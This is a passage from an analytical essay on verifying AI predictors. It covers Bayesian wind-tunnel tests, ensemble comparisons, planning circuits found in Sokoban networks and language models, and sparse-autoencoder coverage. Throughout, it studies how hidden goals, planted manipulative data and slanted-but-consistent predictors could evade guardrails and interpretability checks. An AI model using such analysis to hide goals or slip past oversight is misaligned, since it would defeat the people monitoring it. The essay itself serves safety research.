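Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, designed tasks for this kind of comparison and called them Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, a random rule pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different output symbol. The network sees some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Under the exact posterior, every output not yet seen is equally likely. Over 2,000 new rules, the entropy of a 2.67-million-parameter transformer's predictions matched the entropy of the exact posterior to within 0.003 bits on average. For new inputs, the average total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes, was 0.027. A network that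 was completely wrong on one query in 37 and exact on the others would have the same average distance. Agarwal and colleagues also examined the error at each position and plotted individual sequences, which makes such a pattern unlikely.

In another task, the network had to track a hidden state that changes at random and produces visible symbols. Its entropy error was 0.000075 bits at the sequence length it trained on and 0.029 bits at two and a half times that length. A second transformer of almost the same size, trained for a comparison of architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits at the original length, about 650 times as large. So details of design and training can greatly change the error even when network size stays about the same.

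A follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), shows that the match can fail on a closely related task and that scale may not fix it. The network had to infer which family of rules had generated the data. There were 16 symbols in a known circular order, and the rule was equally likely to be a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same number of places, or an arbitrary pairing. After three examples that fit a rotation, the exact probability of a rotation is 0.995.

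When the symbols were ordinary numbers, a network with 2.8 million parameters had an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million had an error of 0.005. Dalal and colleagues then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a key at the start. With the relabelled symbols, the error was 1.28 bits at 2.8 million parameters and 1.17 bits at 316 million. A network could learn to decode the key perfectly, but its accuracy reached only 18.6% when it had to combine decoding with addition.

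These errors look like failures of learning and show no sign of a goal. They are still a reason not to rely on the designers' expectation that more computation brings a network closer to the posterior. Here, 112 times as many parameters made almost no difference, and training a 25-million-parameter version for more than three times as long didn't help either. A different training method might work, but a developer without the exact answer might not know that one was needed.

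### Where the exact answer runs out

The number of directed acyclic graphs on $n$ labelled nodes follows a recurrence, starting from $a_0 = 1$:

$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k} 2^{k(n-k)} a_{n-k}$$

In each term, $k$ nodes have no incoming arrows. Each of them may or may not point to each of the other $n-k$ nodes, which gives the power of two, and the alternating sign corrects for double counting. The table shows how long a computer would need to score every graph at a billion per second.

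| Nodes | Directed acyclic graphs | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.00003 seconds |
| 7 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 second |
| 10 | $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 130 years |
| 20 | $2.3 \times 10^{72}$ | $7 \times 10^{55}$ years |

Deleu and colleagues put the practical limit at five nodes. A faster program could go a little further, but each additional node multiplies the work by a larger factor than the last.

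An exact answer can be available even when a problem is very large. The symbol-pairing task has $20!$ possible rules, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, which is close to the number of graphs on ten nodes. Its posterior is still easy to write down because the rules are interchangeable apart from the pairs already seen. Exact checks therefore depend on the problem having a convenient structure, and this biases the evidence. For example, *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a trained transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator, but the test used a small number of candidate distributions, chosen so that the exact estimator was easy to compute. Problems with short exact solutions may also be the ones that networks learn best. No one knows how to exploit any such structure in the statements that a general predictor would judge.

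### What can replace it

One substitute for an exact answer is to test whether a network's answers to related queries are consistent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, and changing labels should not change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues tested the second property by shuffling the labels of the hidden states, and the network's error hardly changed. These tests need no reference answer, so they work at any size.

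But answers can be perfectly consistent and still slanted. Let $w$ be a complete description of the world, and let $H(w)$ be 1 if a certain harm occurs in it and 0 otherwise. Consider a predictor that answers every query from the distribution

$$Q(w) \propto P_n(w)\,e^{-cH(w)}$$

With $c = \ln 10$, the predictor divides the odds of the harm by ten, which turns a 20% risk into 2.4%. Consistency tests would never detect this, because all its answers come from a single distribution and so obey every law of probability.

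The GFlowNet condition is stricter because the score ties each step to the prior and the data. Researchers can test it on sampled steps in a space of any size if they can calculate a score for each complete hypothesis. But small errors can accumulate. If each of 100 steps were off by 5% in the same direction, the network would produce a 100-arrow graph about 130 times too often or too rarely, compared with the empty graph. Deleu and colleagues suspected that their network did not closely satisfy the condition at 50 nodes, where graphs had about 100 arrows on average and the results were more variable.

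Held-out data, which researchers keep out of training, lets them check a network against reality. At 20 nodes, Deleu and colleagues found that the GFlowNet's graphs explained such data about as well as the true graph did. This check can't detect errors about anything the data leaves open. In that study's models, $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$ can fit passive observations equally well, so the posterior may split its weight equally between them. A network that put all its weight on $X \to Y$ would predict held-out observations just as accurately, but it would go wrong when predicting what would happen if someone forced $Y$ to change. The guardrail's questions are of this type, since they concern what would happen if the system released an answer.

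Comparison with a known truth can even make a worse approximation of the posterior look better. On another set of protein measurements, graphs from BCD Nets differed from the reference graph by about 18 arrows on average, compared with 23 for the GFlowNet. But 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained only two different graphs, so they expressed almost none of the uncertainty that a posterior should.

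Researchers can also compare the network with an approximation of the posterior from a slower, more reliable method, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC moves among hypotheses and, in a long enough run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) compared a prior-data fitted network with a large MCMC computation on realistic tables of data. The network's results were very close to the MCMC results, and most of the remaining difference was on a small share of inputs. They point out that in earlier tests by Müller and colleagues, the MCMC reference had done worse than the network. When the reference is approximate, a discrepancy may come from an error in either the network or the reference, and the reference omits any hypothesis that the sampler never reaches.

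For the priors that developers actually use, even this reference is unavailable, so Hülskamp and colleagues compared independently trained networks with one another. Let $p$ be the exact posterior, $q_1, \dots, q_K$ the networks' answers, $\bar{q}$ their average and $D$ the divergence between two distributions. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(p \,\|\, q_k) = D(p \,\|\, \bar{q}) + \Delta$$

The term $\Delta$ comes from differences between the networks, and researchers can estimate it under the training prior without knowing $p$. The other term is the error that the networks share, which comparing them cannot reveal. If eight networks all understated the same risk by the same amount, their estimates would match. This seriously limits the use of such comparisons to detect hidden goals, because a goal that training tends to produce could appear in every network.

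As Hülskamp and colleagues increased the training data, the part of the error due to limited data fell 30- to 50-fold. But beyond about 10,000 training datasets, the rate at which two networks chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for the main architecture. Increasing the networks from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced that rate from 7.5% to 5.9%. They think the remaining disagreements occur on inputs that are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training loss. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes could well be rare in the same way.

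A last option is to give a large network a small problem. Dalal and colleagues gave one of their symbol-pairing tasks to several commercial language models. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but they were not accurate. GPT-4o did best at estimating the probability of the correct family of rules, and its implied probability was still off by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.004 for a small network trained for the task. The comparison is rough, since the commercial models weren't trained on the task and the researchers could see only part of their output distributions. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because few goals would lead it to misreport the answer to a puzzle about abstract symbols.

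### Hypotheses that contain agents

Causal graphs and symbol pairings don't involve agents, but a predictor for ordinary statements also has to consider explanations in which agents produced the data for their own purposes. Many of these are mundane, such as a company understating a drug's side effects. Others could involve the predictor itself, such as someone planting accurate-looking records because they expect a predictor to train on them and want its answers on one subject to be wrong.

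This weakens what a match with the posterior would prove. The network would still have no goal of its own, but the posterior could give weight to a hypothetical manipulator, and the network would faithfully reproduce the consequences. More data might not help. Let $A$ be an honest explanation, and let $B$ add an agent who has behaved honestly in all the data so far. If $B$ takes $b$ more bits to describe and both fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their ratio where the prior put it:

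$$\frac{P(B \mid D_n)}{P(A \mid D_n)} = \frac{P_0(B)}{P_0(A)} = 2^{-b}$$

The protection then depends entirely on $b$, and no experiment on graphs or symbols measures how many extra bits a manipulator would cost.

One reply is that the Scientist AI design would make explanations of this kind visible. Bengio and colleagues have the Explainer write its latent statements in natural language, and the system can return them with the answer, so an explanation that relied on a manipulator would have to mention one. Another is that a predictor that assigns significant probability to a manipulator should also give the guardrail a higher estimate of harm.

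Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If explanations with a manipulator have total weight $w$, the estimated probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = (1-w)\,p_{\text{honest}} + w\,p_{\text{manipulator}} \ge (1-w)\,p_{\text{honest}}$$

A manipulator with a weight of 0.001 can therefore lower the estimate by at most 0.1% of its value, but can raise it a lot. Such explanations would need at least half of the total weight to halve the estimate.

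Visibility is less certain. A one-pass answer comes with no written explanation, and even when the Explainer runs, an explanation with a weight of 0.001 would appear in only about 1% of sets of ten samples. The harm estimate has a different problem, because the guardrail responds to the increase in harm compared with silence. If the honest explanations give a 1% chance of harm under silence and 5% if the system answers, the log-odds increase by 1.65. Adding a manipulator with a 10% weight, who would cause the harm with 90% probability in either case, raises the estimates to 9.9% and 13.5% but reduces the increase in log-odds to 0.35. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would then release an answer it would have withheld without the manipulator. The reply works best when the manipulator needs the predictor's answer to do harm.

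In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the predictor doesn't exist or has no effect. This would remove forecasts that come true only because the predictor made them. It would not undo earlier tampering, since the planted records would still be in the data. The 2026 design requires that nobody has adversarially curated the observations. Developers might be able to enforce that, but the predictor would still have to judge how likely tampering was.

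Part of this can be checked exactly. Researchers could build a small world in which one candidate data source misreports only when it expects a predictor to rely on it. They could then enumerate the possible explanations and see whether a trained network gives that source the correct weight. None of the experiments above included a candidate source of this kind.

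## Search and planning found inside small networks

When nobody can compute the exact posterior, researchers can look inside the network for the computation that a hidden goal would need. One candidate is search over possible futures. To steer people towards an outcome, a predictor would have to work out which answers lead there, and an obvious way to do that is to compare possible answers by their predicted effects. Researchers have found search-like computation in several networks small enough to examine closely.

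### Search, plans and goals

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. A robot that has memorised a single route therefore has a plan but does not search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent is planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

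Neither definition specifies what the plans are for. In general, a search picks the best candidate from a set $A$ according to some score $V$:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} V(a)$$

An honest predictor may search for the best explanation of its data or for a chess player's best move. The search serves a hidden goal only if $A$ contains the network's own answers and $V$ depends on what those answers would cause. These searches could all use similar circuitry, so finding one doesn't reveal its purpose.

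A system can also have a goal without searching when it answers. A chess player who follows a memorised opening is trying to win without calculating anything, and a check that looks only for search would miss a predictor that pursued a goal in the same way.

A check for search can therefore flag harmless predictors as well as miss ones with hidden goals. Suppose 1% of capable predictors have a hidden goal, and search is detectable in 95% of those and in 90% of the harmless ones, because it also helps with honest prediction. Finding search would raise the probability of a hidden goal only from 1% to 1.05%, and finding none would lower it to about 0.5%.

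### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The most closely studied network for this game is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It is trained by reinforcement learning and has no built-in model of how moves change the board.

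The DRC solves more levels if researchers make it wait before its first move. Six idle steps raise its success rate by 4.7%. This suggested that the network was planning, but other learned tricks could have produced the same behaviour.

Bush and colleagues tested for two concepts they had chosen in advance: the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, on the 32 numbers a layer stored for each square. The probes predicted both concepts far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board.

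A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether altering the network's activity changed the agent's behavior. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, then altered the activity to represent the long route as the one the agent would take and the short route as one it would never take. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations.

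Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and found that a probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster while it was circling than during other steps, and forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The network had apparently learned to circle to gain more time for planning, although it was not explicitly trained to do so.

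### What the first inspection missed

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that this network did not search by comparing several plans. They had looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. The benefit of waiting also did not track the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network again and found competing plans and a mechanism for choosing between them. The network stores its working memory in 96 channels, each laid out as a grid that matches the board. High activity at a square in one channel might mean "push a box right from here". The network builds a plan in these steps:

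1. The image of the board activates squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. The weights extend these fragments a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it.
4. Where two paths conflict, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Experiments supported this account. Erasing the long-term contents of the 59 channels that carried paths cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers removed the connections that let two paths suppress each other, both paths stayed active. The main components also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

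The 2025 paper also suggests why the earlier search for a value failed. The strength of a path's activity works roughly like a value, but it doesn't reflect the path's length, even though the training reward subtracted 0.1 per step. The network usually chooses shorter paths because their two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network behaves as if it prefers short routes, but a researcher would not find an internal quantity that represents this preference. A hidden goal in a predictor could be just as hard to locate if it were spread across the dynamics of a computation.

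The researchers conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned optimiser. That seems a fair description of its box-pushing, but it is little evidence of how often predictors acquire goals, because the researchers rewarded this network for getting boxes onto targets, and consequence-invariant training excludes rewards of that kind.

Using a game also made the researchers' work much easier. They knew the rules, the four possible moves and the intended goal. The architecture gave each square its own place in memory, and they could label their training data by letting a game finish and recording what the agent did. A general predictor has no board on which to look for its plans. If it were steering towards some outcome, researchers would already need to know that outcome to label examples with it.

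### Chess, regression and rhymes

Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess-playing network. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. Look-ahead is also relatively easy to recognise in chess, because investigators know the rules and can calculate a strong continuation to look for, whereas questions about politics or biology have no comparable list of legal moves.

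Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to the Scientist AI. They argued that transformers can carry out linear regression while making a prediction. In the simplest version of the task, the network receives pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ and must predict $y$ for a new $x$. Regression does this by finding the slope $w$ that minimises the squared error. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4.1), the best slope through the origin is 2.04, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6.12.

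Taufeeque and colleagues accept this as optimisation but say that it isn't agentic behaviour. Bayesian prediction supports the distinction. If the prior over slopes and the noise are both Gaussian, the posterior mean is the value of $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how large the noise is compared with the prior's spread. An honest Bayesian answer is therefore itself the solution to an optimisation problem, and a check that treated all internal optimisation as suspicious would reject a network for doing its job. Investigators can recognise this case because they know the regression formula and can compare the network with it. They have no such formula for most of the statements that a general predictor would judge.

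Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found planning in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". It represented the rhyming word before it began writing the line, and changing that representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. The researchers knew that the second line of a couplet has to end in a rhyme, so they could guess what the plan contained and when the model would carry it out. Researchers looking for a plan to shift someone's beliefs over many separate queries would have neither of these clues.

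### Planning across one model family

Lindsey and colleagues studied one model, so their result doesn't show at what model size this kind of planning appears. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for it in five Qwen-3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

"Latent Planning Emerges with Scale" sets two conditions for planning that a model doesn't write down. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that fit the later one. If a model represents "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas" and this causes it to write "Austin" later, it meets only the first condition, because it would have written "is" in between anyway.

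Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. They decomposed the models' activity into interpretable features and identified those that represented the upcoming noun. Switching these features off made successful models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had failed, amplifying them fivefold greatly improved its choices, while amplifying random features did not.

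| Model size | Correct use of "an" | Features for the coming noun | Planning in rhyming couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never; always chose "a" | Seldom active | No clear evidence |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, improving with size | Active mainly when the model succeeded | At 8 billion, rhyme features influenced the final word |
| 14 billion | More than 80% | Many active even when the model failed | Rhyme features influenced the final word, but the line did not clearly prepare for it |

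In a similar test with "is" and "are", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the failures were not simply due to being unable to work out the noun or number that came next.

Couplets required planning further ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered its rhyme features to favour a different sound, it ended the line with that sound about 40% of the time. They then removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new sound. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the altered line led up to that rhyme no better than the original did.

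The size at which planning appears therefore depends on the task and the test. The model with 4 billion parameters already had features that help it plan one word ahead, though its answers weren't yet reliable. It was still doubtful that the 14-billion-parameter model planned a whole line, though Lindsey and colleagues had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A developer who tested only the Qwen models on couplets could easily have concluded that language models don't plan their lines.

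Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models did not use one general planning circuit. They learned to plan on some tasks but not others, probably because common tasks contribute more to the training loss. This makes it harder to use a circuit from a small model as a template for a large one. But they cite earlier work in which a small open model and a much larger Claude model appeared to use similar circuits for multi-step reasoning, so some mechanisms may carry over to larger models.

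Probes give broader but weaker evidence. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict features of a model's coming response from its internal activity. Within each of four model families, covering sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models, but this pattern did not hold across families. Hanna and Ameisen object that successful prediction doesn't show that a model plans, since a probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6.

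Some components of planning may hardly improve as models get larger. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates operational ability from structural enumeration, the ability to explore a large space of combinations. Operational ability rose steeply with model size, but structural enumeration stayed almost flat. This could be reassuring if dangerous planning required exploring many possible futures. But the flat trend in language models might not apply to a predictor that learns differently, because training can apparently matter more than size. The DRC learned to extend and compare paths with only 1.29 million parameters because its training rewarded solving puzzles.

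Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan than ordinary language-model training does. In ordinary training, the model receives the correct previous word even if it would have chosen the wrong one, so poor planning does little harm to its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. The Scientist AI's predictor answers in one pass with a single probability, so it has no later words to plan for. The Explainer writes longer arguments, so planning within an answer would be more useful to it.

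### Very small networks that resist explanation

One response to these difficulties would be to explain a network completely enough to reveal any hidden goal. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tests whether anyone can do this on a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

The models that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number $x_t$ at a time and update $d$ hidden values:

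$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden values into a score for each position. For a list of length $n$, the model has $d^2 + d + nd$ parameters.

| Hidden values | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
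| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of the model's accuracy that is derived from its weights rather than from running it on examples. ARC's practical standard is that the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. Its stricter standard, for a full understanding, is that the surprising facts the explanation leaves unexplained or has to check should total no more bits than the optimisation that went into selecting the model.

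The 10-parameter model meets both standards. Its output consists of a few linear pieces, which ARC checked one at a time. This gave an estimated error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, and the explanation required about 40 bits of surprise. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work.

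Neither approach was enough for the 432-parameter model. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do, including one that tracks the largest number seen before the latest input. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and small approximation errors matter more as the neurons get more complicated. ARC also built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons, which used similar features and was 99% accurate. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to that design, and it says that even an estimate as good as random testing would be a major research breakthrough. The DRC has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the trained network.

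A check for hidden goals might not need such a complete explanation. Investigators found the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku without accounting for all the model's errors, and a dangerous goal might have an equally visible mechanism. But ARC's standard is too lenient for this purpose in one respect, because it concerns average accuracy. Testing the 432-parameter model on 10,000 random lists would give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A goal that changed one answer in a million would shift accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so an explanation could estimate accuracy as well as random testing does and still miss the goal.

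### Consequences for the miss rate

None of these studies measures how often researchers fail to find a mechanism that is present. The investigators mostly chose networks that already seemed to plan, and they knew what a plan would look like. Estimating a miss rate would require networks with known goals, inspectors who don't know those goals, and a record of every failure. The two DRC papers document one miss, by capable researchers who knew the task and had full access to a small network.

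Incomplete explanations put a rough floor under the miss rate. Let $c$ be the probability that a hidden goal's mechanism involves some part of the network that researchers have explained, and let $m_e$ be the probability that they overlook it even then. If they can't recognise a mechanism that lies entirely in the unexplained part, the miss rate is

$$m = c\,m_e + (1-c)$$

In the DRC, 21 of the 96 channels remained unlabelled. A mechanism that used one channel at random would have a 22% chance of using an unlabelled one. If it used three, the chance that all of them were unlabelled would be only about 1%. For the 432-parameter AlgZoo model, with 11 of 16 neurons unexplained, the equivalent chances are 69% and 29%. Real mechanisms don't occupy random components, but the calculation shows why a goal that needs many components should be harder to overlook.

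The other term, $m_e$, is probably the bigger problem. Researchers label a component by what it does on the inputs they examine, so they could miss a second role that a channel usually meaning "push right" has on rare boards. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal may not produce a single telltale word. Investigators would then have to suspect the right broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, find an internal signal for it, and trace that signal's causes.

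Larger networks could make both terms worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey whose authors include Bengio and Fornasiere, warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them could widen with scale. Better tools might narrow it, but on present evidence a developer who inspects a frontier predictor and finds no harmful search can't justify assuming a miss rate much below 1. If $m = 1$, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is $h$, the same as before the inspection.

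## How much interpretability tools explain as models grow

The miss rate of an inspection depends partly on $c$, the chance that a hidden goal's mechanism involves a part of the network that researchers have explained. For the Sokoban network, researchers could estimate $c$ by counting labelled channels. Large language models have too many components to label by hand, so researchers use automated tools and measure how much of the network's activity the tools explain. If that share held steady as models grew, that would be some reason to trust inspections of large predictors. But almost all the measurements come from language models, not from networks trained to approximate a posterior.

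### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units of explanation. The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in the space of possible neuron activity and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

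A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It takes the activity $x$ of one layer on one token (a word or part of a word), converts it into a long list of numbers called latents, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that latent is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the average of

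$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises latent activity, so most latents stay at zero. Researchers then try to work out what a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Other latents responded to deception and power-seeking, and changing their activity changed what the model wrote. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from lying, a distinction that also applies to predictors.

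Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. The share of latents that were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens rose from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents.

### What counts as coverage

The 65% figure is a share of variance explained:

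$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activity. A score of zero means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average.

Another approach is to replace the layer's real activity with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using a 16-million-latent autoencoder on one layer of GPT-4. Measured against the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. For example, if the model's loss were 2.0 and zeroing the layer raised it to 12.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%, even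 though language models whose losses differ by 0.18 can differ a lot in ability.

Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated that a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation would have the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place. The match is only in average loss, so the altered GPT-4 wouldn't necessarily behave like a smaller model. Still, the missing 1.8% raised the loss as much as a 90% cut in training computation would. That is a large omission for anyone worried about abilities that appear only in the most capable models.

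A third measure is whether the autoencoder recovers concepts that researchers already know. Gao and colleagues made 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and tested how well a single latent could do each. They acknowledge that this relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for the network. Board games give a firmer reference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a transformer trained on records of chess games. Simple probes trained to look for particular board properties scored 0.98 out of 1. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 when one latent had to identify each property and 0.85 when several could contribute, so they lost some of the information the network had.

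These measures can give very different results. Shi and colleagues report an experiment using artificial activity generated from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while a third type recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the first two types explained 71% of the variance and matched 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that autoencoders explained about the same share of variance in a trained 70-million-parameter model as in an untrained copy, so a high share does not prove that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

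### Wider autoencoders and larger models

The unexplained share of variance falls as autoencoders get wider, but ever more slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results. With 64 active latents per token, it reduces to roughly

$$\text{unexplained share} \approx 0.19 + 1.79\,n^{-0.19}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues give their fit for one layer as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$. The table shows the unexplained shares that these formulas imply.

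| Latents | GPT-4, 64 active per token | Gemma 2 9B, about 60 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 47% | 31% |
| 131,072 | 37% | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 31% | 22% |
| 16,777,216 | 26% | 20% (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited | 19% (extrapolated) | 19% (extrapolated) |

On these fits, GPT-4 needs about a million latents to reach the share that Gemma reaches with 16,384. The two studies used different layers and training methods, so the comparison is rough. But Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up. With the number of active latents fixed, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding latents helped them less. This is the most direct evidence that a fixed share of a network's activity gets harder to explain as the network grows.

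Training autoencoders also takes a lot of computation. According to Shi and colleagues, training one public collection of more than 400 autoencoders, for Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Based on the GPT-4 fit, halving the part of the error that depends on width takes about 37 times as many latents.

The constant of about 19% is more worrying, because it would remain however wide the autoencoder became. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activity might have no sparse structure. Engels and colleagues split the unexplained remainder into a part that a linear formula can predict from the original activity and a part that it can't. In the middle layers, the second part stayed about the same size as autoencoders widened. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. A better method of choosing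 which latents to activate cut the total unexplained share by 3% to 5% but barely changed the second part. Both parts made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

Shi and colleagues warn against treating the constant as a proven limit. It comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the measured widths, and it applies to one method of explanation. A tool that allowed for dense or curved representations might capture some of the remainder. Engels and colleagues found that autoencoders on earlier components of the network could predict 4% to 14% of the part that widening did not explain. The constant is only a reason not to assume that more computation will explain the rest.

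Curved representations could also leave a sparse autoencoder with fewer latents for rarer concepts. Language models appear to represent the days of the week, for example, as points around a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) points out that an autoencoder can keep lowering its error by assigning more and more latents to such a shape, each covering a shorter arc.

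In their model, the $i$th most common concept is active on a fraction of tokens proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a curved concept falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ latents cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that an autoencoder with $N$ latents discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a thousand times as many latents would find about 250 times as many concepts. In one simulation, so many latents were used on a single curved concept that an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. When they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early, which would avoid the problem.

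### Written explanations of frontier models

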